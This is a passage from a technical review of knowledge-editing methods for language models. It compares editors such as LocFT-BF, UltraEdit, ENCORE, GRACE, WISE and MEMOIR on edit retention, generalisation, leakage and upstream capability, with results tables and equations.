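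| Dataset | Model | Edits kept | Rewordings | Change in capability | Best rival, edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 75.8% | −0.2 | 66.7% |
| zsRE | Mistral 7B | 98.9% | 49.6% | −2.1 | 40.4% |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5 7B | 98.9% | 74.4% | +0.6 | 54.6% |
| CounterFact | Llama 3 8B | 99.7% | 33.2% | −0.1 | 94.3% |
| CounterFact | Mistral 7B | 99.7% | 39.5% | −3.4 | 57.6% |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% | 11.8% | 0.0 | 68.4% |
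| WikiBigEdit | Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 73.8% | −0.3 | 72.7% |
| WikiBigEdit | Mistral 7B | 98.9% | 75.0% | −2.4 | 60.8% |
| WikiBigEdit | Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 53.3% | +1.3 | 74.2% |

These edit scores are far higher than FT-M's in the same team's earlier study of realistic testing, although the model generates freely in both studies. One likely reason is that the team added an end-of-text token to every training answer, so the edited models learned to stop after answering. They did this for all the editing methods, so it does not explain LocFT-BF's lead.

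The weakest results are on the CounterFact rewordings, which put irrelevant text in front of the original prompt instead of rephrasing it. Qwen gave the new answer to 99.7% of the bare prompts but only 11.8% of the prefixed ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the test, but real prompts often follow other text, so the failure would matter in use. When they also trained each edit with five random prefixes, Qwen's score on unfamiliar prefixes rose to 44.9% and its capability stayed the same.

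The near-zero changes in capability also don't show whether the models kept closely related facts, such as Peter Oduya's employer, because the study replaced the usual locality test with the five benchmarks. It also used three of those benchmarks to help choose the location, which gives LocFT-BF a small advantage on them. But the choices did carry over to medical edits. After 930 of these, the three models kept about 98% of the edits, and their capability was at most 3.4 points below the unedited level.

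With 100,000 zsRE edits, Yang and colleagues report near-perfect edit scores and preserved capability on Llama 3 and the small Qwen model, but declining generalisation. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LocFT-BF kept 99.8% of the edits and capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5, but only 57.6% of the rewordings worked. Across 100,000 edits, about 42,000 facts would be correct in one wording and wrong in another.

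Model size affects generalisation as well as the number of edits. After only 1,000 edits, generalisation fell from 83.4% with 7 billion parameters to between 65% and 68% with 72 billion, depending on the layer. A larger model may be able to fit the exact question with a smaller change that affects rewordings of the question less, but the experiments do not test this.

### When the edits arrive over time

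Breadth-first training needs all the edits at once. Yang and colleagues describe their runs as lifelong or sequential editing, but LocFT-BF revisits all 3,000 edits on every pass, while the competing methods work through them in order. Part of its lead comes from solving an easier problem, in which the developer already has the full list of corrections. If Helen Marsh changes jobs today and the hospital appoints a new director next month, the developer can't train the program on both edits now.

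They reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one by one, and that breadth-first training can incorporate new ones incrementally. The simplest way would be to retrain on all the edits so far, which is practical for products that developers update on a schedule. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit for Llama 3 on zsRE, a run of 3,000 edits takes about 13.5 minutes. If the time per edit stays constant, retraining after every 100 edits would take about 3.5 hours in total, and retraining after every edit would take about 14 days.

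Yang and colleagues do not say whether such retraining should start from the original weights or the latest edited ones, and they ran no experiment with edits that arrive over time. Starting from the original weights keeps earlier damage from building up, but the developer has to keep those weights and every past edit. If retraining starts from the edited weights, it rehearses the old edits, but upstream losses may accumulate from one retraining to the next. Their results come from single runs on a fixed set of edits, so they are better evidence for restarting from the original weights. Even then, a good result is not guaranteed, as Hartvigsen and colleagues found when they retrained a T5 model on its past edits.

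Other editors avoid retraining on the full history. Yu and colleagues replay one stored edit at a time. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) introduces RLSEdit, which treats editing as a running least-squares problem with penalties for moving away from the original parameters and from a set of protected facts. The computation per edit does not grow with the number of past edits. Plain fine-tuning still fails without that retraining. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) trained a new LoRA module for each edit and merged it into the model before the next, and performance had degraded badly by 6,000 edits.

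### Why normalised updates stay stable

Some editors keep working through long sequences of edits without revisiting old ones. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports high accuracy after as many as two million edits, compared with 100,000 for LocFT-BF. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this resilience to "lifelong normalisation", a step that both UltraEdit and RLEdit use.

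For each edit, the editor computes $v$, the slope of the loss with respect to the output of the layer it is going to change. It also keeps a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these slopes over all the edits so far. It then normalises each component of the new slope:

$$\tilde v = \frac{v - m}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes whatever the edits have in common. Suppose four edits have slopes $(5,1,0)$, $(5,-1,0)$, $(5,0,1)$ and $(5,0,-1)$. Without normalisation, all four change the weights mainly in the first direction, and the changes add up, much like the repeated changes to one small set of weights in the image-and-text models. Subtracting the mean, $(5,0,0)$, leaves $(0,1,0)$ for the first edit and $(0,0,1)$ for the third, which are perpendicular. Dividing by the standard deviation then keeps the updates at a similar size throughout the run.

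The editor turns the normalised slopes into a weight change $\Delta$ by ridge regression:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta H - V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The columns of $H$ are the layer's inputs for the current edits. The columns of $V$ are the desired changes in the layer's output, computed from the normalised slopes, and $\lambda$ penalises large changes to the weights.

Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the updates have bounded size and those for unrelated edits become perpendicular on average. They describe a loop in which small updates change the model slowly, so the running mean and standard deviation stay accurate, which keeps the next updates well scaled. This would explain the surprising finding that the second half of a sequence scored better when the editor had already made the first half than when it started in the middle, because the early edits improved the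 estimates used for later ones.

Their own editor, StableEdit, therefore begins with a warm-up set of edits and also removes correlations between the components of the slope. The warm-up edits don't have to resemble the real ones. On Mistral, warming up with medical facts gave 87.6% edit success on zsRE, against 87.4% after warming up on zsRE itself.

Measurements partly support the theory. Over 20,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, consecutive updates from UltraEdit and StableEdit were almost perpendicular, while those from plain fine-tuning were not. But updates made thousands of edits later can also damage an edit, and comparing consecutive updates does not test for this. The proof also assumes that the distribution of slopes stabilises quickly. As evidence, Ma and colleagues show that the running estimates change less and less, but a running mean does this anyway because each new batch is a smaller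 share of the total.

When StableEdit was run without normalisation on Mistral and WikiBigEdit, edit success after 20,000 edits was 39.13%, compared with 78.9% with normalisation. The unedited model scored 39.14%, and its generalisation and specificity scores were also within 0.03 points, so the edits had barely changed the model. Ma and colleagues report that updates became tiny without normalisation. The test therefore shows a failure to learn and gives little evidence about forgetting. A fairer test would retune the step size after removing normalisation.

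Normalisation alone is also not enough. MEND and MALMEN use it, and both scored below 4% on zsRE after 20,000 edits to Llama 3. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the usual weakness of trained editors, which are trained on a model that editing then changes.

UltraEdit's high scores depend heavily on how answers are marked. Ma and colleagues used token matching, and UltraEdit scored 90.1% on zsRE after 20,000 edits to Llama 3. When Yang and colleagues let the same model generate freely, UltraEdit scored 34.9% after only 3,000 edits. They also found that capability fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits with both UltraEdit and RLEdit. Ma and colleagues found capability largely stable up to 30,000 edits, but they measured it on language-understanding tasks that mostly involve choosing a label, which is easier than producing an answer.

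The number of edits per step may also matter. Ma and colleagues applied 100 edits at each step, which averages out some of the differences between the edits. RLEdit was less effective in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, which applied one edit per step.

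## Testing whether a single edit has been overfitted

A long run of edits can ruin a model as the changes accumulate, but a single edit to a fresh model can already be overfitted. Researchers use the word for three different faults, and each needs its own test. After the edit that moves Helen Marsh to Calder Rail, a tester could ask:

| Fault | Test question | Sign of overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Wording-bound edit | Which company employs Helen Marsh? | The model still answers "Norfield Bank" |
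| Leakage | Where was Helen Marsh born? | The model answers "Calder Rail" |
| Overconfidence | Who does Helen Marsh work for? | The model gives "Calder Rail" a probability of 99%, but gives ordinary facts about 50% |

An edit can also leak to other subjects through the relation, so that the model names Calder Rail as Peter Oduya's employer. AlphaEdit's edits about people's ages were tied to their wording, and its score dropped 93 points when the questions were reworded.

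### The EVOKE benchmark

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, brought several tests for leakage together in EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 edits that draws partly on CounterFact and other earlier datasets. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. Four tasks then ask questions to which "Philadelphia" is a wrong answer:

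- **Multi-hop reasoning:** Which food is Spike Hughes's home city famous for? (cheesesteaks)
- **Prefix distraction:** Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from … (London)
- **Subject specificity:** The profession of Spike Hughes is … (musician)
- **Relation specificity:** Max Mosley originates from … (London)

The multi-hop question also tests generalisation, and the other three test locality.

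For a test question $q$, let $o^*$ be the edit's new answer, $a$ the correct answer to $q$ after the edit, and $o$ the correct answer to $q$ before it. Three scores are average probabilities:

$$\text{DP} = P(o^* \mid q), \qquad \text{CAP} = P(a \mid q), \qquad \text{OAP} = P(o \mid q).$$

They stand for direct probability, correct answer probability and original answer probability. Two more scores count questions:

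$$\begin{aligned}
\text{EOS} &= \text{share of questions where } P(a \mid q) > P(o^* \mid q)\\
\text{AMS} &= \text{share of questions where } P(a \mid q) > P(o \mid q).
\end{aligned}$$

The answer modify score (AMS) measures whether the correct answer has become more likely than the old one. A higher editing overfit score (EOS) means less overfitting, despite the name.

The table gives results for GPT-J after single edits. The first two columns show how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, and the other four give EOS. FT-L is fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight may move.

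| Editor | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Multi-hop | Prefix | Subject | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.3% | 15.5% | 94.2% | 64.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100% | 97.7% | 25.6% | 4.6% | 61.5% | 9.7% |
| FT-L | 99.8% | 45.4% | 85.8% | 56.3% | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| MEND | 96.9% | 54.2% | 84.4% | 29.4% | 33.8% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.3% | 34.9% | 32.6% | 6.8% | 79.6% |
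| MEMIT | 100% | 95.2% | 50.5% | 39.3% | 17.7% | 82.1% |

After an edit with ROME or MEMIT, a model often gives the new answer to other questions about the same subject, but rarely to questions about the same relation for a different subject. Both methods attach the new answer to the vector that represents the subject, so editing another fact about Spike Hughes can also change the model's answer about his profession. On questions like this, GPT-J edited with ROME gave the edit's answer an average probability of 54% and the correct answer 1.8%. With plain fine-tuning, the new answer appeared mostly on questions about the same relation for a different subject.

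FT-L's fault is nearly the opposite of ROME's. It seldom gives the edited answer to prompts where that answer is wrong, but more than half of its edits fail when the prompt is reworded. Zhang and colleagues count those edits as unsuccessful, so they discount FT-L's good overfitting scores.

As with edit retention, an editor's score needs to be compared with the unedited model's. Before editing, GPT-J already preferred the distracting answer on about a third of the prefix questions, so only a drop below its original 64.8% can count against an editor.

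When Zhang and colleagues added rewordings of each edit to MEMIT's training prompts, the edits worked better on reworded prompts, but all four leakage scores got worse. Adding other facts about the same subject improved all four scores. Editing in larger batches made little difference, probably because each fact still had only one example.

The same paper proposes a remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), which trains the edited model to imitate the unedited model when the unedited model is given the new fact in its prompt, as in "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs." The training matches both the internal representation of the subject and the next-token probabilities. With LTI, ROME's subject score on GPT-J rose from 6.8% to 28.4%, still far below the unedited model's 80.4%, and its multi-hop score doubled to 69.8%. Without matching the next-token probabilities, ROME with LTI did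 about as badly as ROME alone.

### Why overfitted models score well on edit success

A model that answered "Calder Rail" to every question would score 100% on both edit success and generalisation for Helen Marsh's edit. Both measures use only questions whose correct answer is the new one, so raising that answer's probability everywhere can never lower either score. Testing with reworded questions can show that an edit works only for its original wording, but not that the new answer has leaked into questions where it is wrong.

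Candidate comparison also fails to detect overconfidence. Once the new answer is more probable than the old one, raising its probability further, even to 99%, does not change the score. Yet most editors minimise $-\log P(o^* \mid q)$, which keeps falling long after the edit has passed the test.

Locality questions reveal an edit's side effects only if they test the kind of fact the edit disturbs. CounterFact's locality questions use the same relation as the edit, and ROME looks almost harmless on these, with the score dropping from 84.3% to 79.6%. Detecting the damage to other facts about the same subject requires questions about those facts.

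### Later results on EVOKE

*REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds a learned vector to the internal activations whenever a classifier labels the prompt as related to the edit. On Llama 3.1 8B, REACT's EOS on subject questions was 98.2%, compared with 21.4% for MEMIT and zero for plain fine-tuning.

GRACE scored 93.0% on the same questions because its edits rarely took effect and so had little chance to leak. They worked on only 1.0% of CounterFact rewordings. This weakness shows in GRACE's AMS on the multi-hop questions, which was 42.1%, compared with 77.8% for REACT.

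But REACT leads on AMS because it makes the old answer less probable, without making the correct one more probable. On the multi-hop questions, the old answer had a probability of 5.1% with REACT and 36.5% with GRACE, while the correct answer had 30.9% and 32.8%. On subject questions, the correct answer had a probability of 30.0% with REACT and 56.1% with GRACE. EOS doesn't reflect this gap because REACT reduced the probability of the edit's answer to almost zero, so the correct answer can be more probable than the edit's answer even when weakened. Zhong and colleagues describe REACT's moderate probabilities as deliberate caution. They report no scores for the unedited models, so we can't tell how much of the gap is damage. They list effects on broader abilities as an open question.

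In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same leakage in newer models. They also asked the edited models the multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for correct use of the new fact. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The middle columns give the share of questions where the edit's answer was more probable than the correct one, so lower is better.

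| Editor | Subject | Relation | Multi-hop | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.3% | 13.8% | 5.5% | 6.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.7% | 93.1% | 66.9% | 49.6 |
| MEND | 51.3% | 84.4% | 57.5% | 43.0 |
| ROME | 67.3% | 18.4% | 30.2% | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 75.3% | 18.6% | 28.6% | 60.8 |

After an edit changed the location of Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, the MEMIT-edited model correctly listed German, French, Italian and Romansh as Switzerland's official languages. It also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, although the edit did not specify a canton. Replies tended to succeed or fail completely. With ROME, 56.7% of replies got full marks and 24.2% got zero.

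Ye and colleagues conclude that the usual tests understate what edited models can do, because a chat model can reason from the new fact one step at a time. The result shows that leakage under EVOKE's test need not ruin a written answer, but it is weaker evidence that the chat format made the difference. In the ordinary test, the model edited with ROME already ranked the correct answer above the edit's answer on about 70% of the multi-hop questions, and the judge did not score any replies written without the chat format. Ye and colleagues also didn't put the subject questions, where ROME and MEMIT leak most, in chat form.

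The paper reports that chat scores rose with the underlying model's ability. This holds for ROME and MEMIT across the four models tested, but not for plain fine-tuning, which scored 33.0 on a model with half a billion parameters and 17.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Overconfident edits and growing weights

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), later retitled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured overconfidence directly. They compared the average probability of CounterFact facts in the unedited model with that of 1,000 facts edited one at a time. EMMET is a version of ROME that can also edit facts in batches.

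| Model | Ordinary facts | EMMET | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The ordinary average may include facts the model barely knew, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, a probability of 0.99 for almost every edit is hard to explain as normal recall.

These editors overfit because of how they find the target vector (ROME's $v_*$) before changing any weights. They search for it by gradient descent and continue well after the new answer has become the model's first choice. Gupta and colleagues stop the search once the new answer is the most probable next token after every random prefix used in the search, or a few steps later. On Llama 3, early stopping lowered the average probability of the new answer to 0.61 for EMMET, 0.41 for MEMIT and 0.33 for AlphaEdit.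 It also cut editing time by 39–76% across the models and editors.

Early stopping can halt an edit too soon. With it, MEMIT's edits to GPT-2 XL ended at 0.14, well below the value for an ordinary fact, and after 10,000 edits MEMIT scored six points lower on rewordings than it did without early stopping.

The other problem is that the edited weight matrix keeps growing. Over 10,000 edits to Llama 3, its norm (the overall size of its entries) roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. This matters because a language model adds up the outputs of its layers:

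$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} a^i + \sum_{i=1}^{L} m^i,$$

where $h^0$ represents the input token, and $a^i$ and $m^i$ are the outputs of layer $i$'s attention and feed-forward modules. Suppose one layer contributes a vector of length 1, at right angles to a total of length 10 from everything else. The sum then points 84 degrees away from that layer's vector. If the layer's output grows tenfold, the angle falls to 45 degrees, and the layer counts for as much as the rest of the network together.

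In the unedited Llama 3, layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the summed lengths of all these outputs. After 10,000 edits, it accounted for 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, whose five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", because the edited layers' outputs determine the model's answer by outweighing those of the other layers.

A larger matrix doesn't always produce larger outputs, though. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) also found that the edited matrix always grew, but that the average norm of the activations fell after editing. The measured shares are therefore better evidence for the explanation than the matrix's growth is.

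To limit growth, Gupta and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda_n\|\Delta\|^2$ on the size of each weight change to MEMIT's objective. They call the combination with early stopping ENCORE. These are the results for Llama 3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Editor | Edits | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts | Variety of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 373 |
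| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 561 |
| With norm limit | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% | 524 |

The first three columns use candidate comparison, so a ruined model would score 50%. The last column is an entropy measure that falls when the text becomes repetitive. The norm limit saved most of the edits, but on its own it left the model's writing as repetitive as before.

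Gupta and colleagues report no noticeable loss on six downstream tasks with ENCORE. These tasks mostly involve choosing a label or an option, and with 100 examples each, their average has a standard error of roughly two points. ENCORE did less well on neighbouring facts, where an unedited Llama 3 scores about 90% and ENCORE kept only about a quarter of that margin above chance. Its advantage also depends on the dataset. On zsRE, plain MEMIT kept 96.5% of its Llama 3 edits, while ENCORE kept 93.2%.

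### Does overfitting cause the upstream loss?

Gupta and colleagues think overconfidence is one of the causes. Their main evidence is that early stopping kept downstream scores up for longer with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. With EMMET, however, early stopping removed most of the overconfidence but did not improve downstream scores. If overconfidence itself did the harm, EMMET should have gained the most, since its edits to the Llama models were the most overconfident. Early stopping also gives the target vector less time to move away from its starting point, so the benefit for MEMIT and AlphaEdit may have come from smaller weight changes.

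The results of limiting the norm support the same conclusion, at least for MEMIT. The limit accounted for most of the downstream improvement on Llama 2, while Llama 3 needed both remedies. The limit did not help EMMET, whose downstream scores got worse at one setting and stayed about the same at a stricter one.

A cleaner test comes from Liu and colleagues in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. In a simplified version of locate-then-edit, they show that edit $n$ changes the size of the matrix by

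$$\|W_n\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}\|^2 = \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2},$$

where $k$ is the edit's key and $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ are the layer's outputs for it before and after. The search usually finds a target longer than the old output, so the matrix grows. A larger matrix then leads to longer targets, and growth becomes roughly exponential.

Their remedy rescales every target to the typical length of a target found on the unedited model. The search for each target runs as long as before, so a first edit should be about as overconfident as usual. Yet with rescaling, editing methods lasted more than four times as many edits on average before their scores broke down. After 500 MEMIT edits, the model's internal representations of 1,000 unrelated factual prompts stayed close to their original positions with rescaling but drifted far without it. Collapse over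 a long run therefore seems to depend more on accumulated growth than on how overconfident each edit is.

The size of the weight change may not be the whole explanation either. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) argues that sequential edits mainly disturb the directions in the weights that support general abilities. If so, a small change in those directions could do more harm than a large change in others.

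An edit can be bound to its wording without any upstream loss. When Yang and colleagues edited Qwen with LocFT-BF, most CounterFact edits failed once other text preceded the prompt, yet the model's capability did not change. When they edited Mistral with breadth-first fine-tuning, the edits worked for most rewordings, but the model's capability was ruined.

The evidence is thinnest for leakage. The main EVOKE experiments and those of Ye and colleagues tested single edits and did not measure upstream retention. But one of Ye and colleagues' results suggests that leakage and collapse share a cause. MEMIT normally searches for its target in very large steps, which produce vectors far longer than the model's own. When Ye and colleagues cut the step size to a fiftieth and allowed 100 steps instead of 25, the vectors returned to a normal length, and the edited Llama 3.1 leaked less than it did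 with LTI.

Testing whether leaky edits also do more upstream damage would require measuring leakage and upstream loss over the same sequence of edits, with weight changes of matched size. *FisherEdit* used EVOKE for sequential edits to Olmo-3 7B, but its EVOKE results cover only edit success, generalisation and specificity, so they don't test this link.

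## Comparing editors whose scores trade against each other

Every comparison of editors should include one that does nothing. It uses no computing time, keeps all upstream knowledge and never damages an earlier edit. It also scores 100% on locality wherever locality means agreement with the initial model, as it does in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its only fault is that it corrects no mistakes, which an average of several scores can obscure.

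### Defer and the do-nothing baseline

At the end of Hartvigsen and colleagues' zsRE run, Defer had the same scores as the unedited T5, 0.72 upstream and 0.31 on the edits. Defer adds two small networks to one layer of the model. One estimates whether an input needs correction, and the other replaces the layer's output when it does. Both keep training as edits arrive. If the first network learns to treat every input as needing no correction, the original model answers everything, whatever the second network has learned.

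A later experiment shows Defer reaching this state step by step. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, ran it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with zsRE edits:

| Edits made | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

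Defer's locality more than doubled between 10 and 100 edits, apparently because it had stopped changing answers. Its final average of 0.54 was still far above those of fine-tuning (0.09), ROME (0.03) and MEMIT (0.00) in the same comparison. In separate work on HiEdit, Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CounterFact, where competing editors with high specificity had largely failed to make the edits.

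### Two averages that disagree

Hartvigsen and colleagues rank editors by the arithmetic mean of the upstream score $u$ and the edit score $e$. The harmonic mean, $2ue/(u+e)$, is a common alternative that penalises a low score more heavily. The last column of this table shows how much weight upstream knowledge can have before leaving the model unedited becomes the better choice.

| Method | Upstream F1 | F1 on the edits | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Break-even upstream weight |
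|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited T5, Defer | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.515 | 0.43 | – |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.825 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 76% |
| EWC | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.665 | 0.63 | 71% |
| Retraining on all past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 60% |
| MEND | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | None |

Retraining has a higher arithmetic mean than doing nothing (0.63 against 0.515) but a slightly lower harmonic mean (about 0.42 against 0.43). Rounding in the published scores could reverse the order of the harmonic means, so they are effectively tied.

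The choice of average decides how much upstream loss a gain on the edits can excuse, and a weighted mean, $wu + (1-w)e$, makes that decision visible. Retraining gained 0.68 on the edits and lost 0.45 upstream, so it breaks even with doing nothing at

$$w = \frac{0.68}{0.68 + 0.45} = 0.60.$$

A developer who gives upstream knowledge more than 60% of the weight is better off leaving the model unedited than retraining it this way. A developer whose model only has to answer questions about the edited facts could reasonably choose retraining. Because readers will weight the two scores differently, a paper should report both alongside the unedited model's.

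Averaging the three measures is also a problem because an editor that does nothing gets a perfect score on locality. After 1,000 edits in the MEMOIR comparison, AlphaEdit scored 0.84 on edited prompts, 0.77 on rewordings and 0.56 on locality, while WISE scored 0.66, 0.64 and 1.00. WISE had the higher average, 0.77 against 0.72, although AlphaEdit did better on edited prompts and rewordings, the two measures of whether the edits worked.

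### When one editor beats another on every measure

We can rank editor A above editor B without weighting the measures if A scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

On the two T5 scores, GRACE beats plain fine-tuning and EWC outright, and the unedited model beats MEND. No option beats GRACE, retraining or the unedited model outright. For retraining, this is only because it scored 0.03 higher than GRACE on the edits, though it scored 0.42 lower upstream. An editor that no other option beats outright can therefore still be a poor choice for almost everyone.

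An outright win also depends on which measures the tester included. GRACE's lead over fine-tuning comes from two scores, neither of which isolates generalisation, and a third measure could undo it. For a fair comparison, the scores must come from the same model, questions and marking, preferably in one team's experiment. For example, *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested Defer on Llama 2 with 1,000 zsRE edits and reported 0.03 on edited prompts, 0.03 on rewordings and 0.74 on locality. The MEMOIR experiments used the same model, dataset and number of edits, and took Defer's settings from *WISE*, but reported 0.57, 0.57 and 0.50. A new editor scoring 0.50 on edited prompts would therefore beat Defer's result in *WISE* but not its result in MEMOIR.

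### How GRACE stores an edit

GRACE leaves all the original weights unchanged and attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry in the codebook has three parts:

- The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the edited prompt.
- The value is a vector trained by gradient descent so that the model gives the new answer when this vector replaces the layer's output.
- The radius sets how close another input must come to the key for the entry to apply.

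For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_i$ and measures its distance $d$ from the incoming vector $h^{l-1}$. The output of layer $l$ is then

$$h^l = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_i) < \epsilon_i\\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ is the entry's value, $\epsilon_i$ is its radius and $f^l$ is the original layer. In models that write text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

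If an edit lies far from every existing entry, GRACE adds a new entry with a standard starting radius. If the edit lies near an entry with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius. If the nearby entry has a different answer, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

Suppose the starting radius is 0.5 and the first edit stores "Who does Helen Marsh work for?" with the answer "Calder Rail". The rewording "Which company employs Helen Marsh?" is 0.8 away, outside the radius, so the model still answers "Norfield Bank". When a developer corrects this answer too, GRACE enlarges the radius to 1.0.

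The question about Peter Oduya's employer lies 0.9 from Helen Marsh's key in the opposite direction. It is now inside her radius, so the model wrongly answers that he works at Calder Rail. When the developer corrects this, GRACE splits the space between the two keys, giving each a radius of 0.45. The model then answers correctly about Peter Oduya, but the rewording about Helen Marsh is 0.8 from her key and now outside her radius. GRACE therefore loses the earlier correction without any change to the weights, and the model again answers "Norfield Bank".

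### What unchanged weights protect

An input outside every radius goes through the same computation as before any edit, so its answer doesn't change. GRACE also makes an edit easy to undo, since a developer can inspect an entry and delete it.

GRACE can change the output for an upstream input only if that input falls inside some entry's radius, so its protection of upstream behavior depends on the radii. It left GPT-2 XL's perplexity on web text almost unchanged, at 15.84 compared with 15.98 before editing, while perplexity on the corrected sentences fell from 132.7 to 7.14. T5's upstream F1 fell by 0.03. The court-ruling classifier's upstream score fell further, from 0.99 to 0.81, although some of that drop may reflect the conflicting topic labels in the data.

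Larger starting radii help edits apply to rewordings but also make them apply to more unrelated inputs. In one run of 1,000 inputs with a starting radius of 0.1, about 60% of the held-out rewordings eventually fell inside some entry's radius, but the codebook grew to 547 entries. The extra storage is small, since the 137 entries in the main T5 experiment contained 0.35% as many numbers as the model. Searching the codebook made the model about 1.3 times slower, and the delay did not grow with the number of entries.

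### The price in rewordings

Wang, Li and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle", in which no earlier editor could keep its edits, generalise them and preserve other answers over a long run of edits. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2, EWC scored 0.76 on edited prompts and 0.69 on rewordings, but 0.08 on locality, which measures how well other answers are preserved. GRACE scored 0.93 on edited prompts and 1.00 on locality, but 0.08 on rewordings.

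Their own editor, WISE, copies one weight matrix and makes all edits in the copy. For each input, it measures how far the copy's output differs from the original's, and uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold set by the stored edits. WISE scored 0.77, 0.72 and 1.00 in the same test. Its edit retention was lower than GRACE's but it generalised far better, so neither editor is better on every measure.

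GRACE had appeared to generalise better in Hartvigsen and colleagues' tests on T5, perhaps partly because those edits included several wordings of each fact, which let GRACE enlarge its radii. The later tests edited one wording and used the rewording only for evaluation. In *ELDER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute GRACE's poor generalisation to the hard boundary around each entry. Two questions with the same meaning can fall on opposite sides of this boundary, whose position depends on a hand-chosen distance measure and starting radius. They instead train a small network to blend several LoRA modules, so that similar inputs get similar blends.

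### MEMOIR at 7,000 and 15,000 edits

MEMOIR also leaves the original weights alone, but it stores its edits in an added matrix, $W_m$, that starts at zero. If $a$ is the vector entering the edited layer and $W_0$ is the original matrix, the output is

$$W_0\,a + W_m(M \odot a),$$

where the mask $M$ keeps some components of $a$ and sets the rest to zero. Training on an edit therefore changes only the columns of $W_m$ that its mask leaves open. On Llama 3, each mask keeps 4,096 of 14,336 components.

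To build the mask, MEMOIR finds the components of $a$ that are largest for this prompt compared with ordinary prompts, then shuffles their positions in a fixed way. Rewordings of a prompt tend to share its large components, so they get similar masks. The shuffle keeps edits from concentrating in the few columns that are active for almost every prompt.

MEMOIR compares each question's mask with those of all stored edits. If the best match shares at least 40% of the kept components, MEMOIR applies the matching edit's mask. Otherwise it switches off the added matrix, and the original model answers. GRACE decides similarly, using distances, but then inserts one fixed vector regardless of the wording, while MEMOIR's correction varies with the input.

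These results are for Llama 3 on zsRE. The scores for edited prompts come from the end of each run, so they measure edit retention.

| Editor | Edits made | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 7,000 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 7,000 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 7,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| MEMOIR | 7,000 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| GRACE | 15,000 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
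| WISE | 15,000 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| MEMOIR | 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

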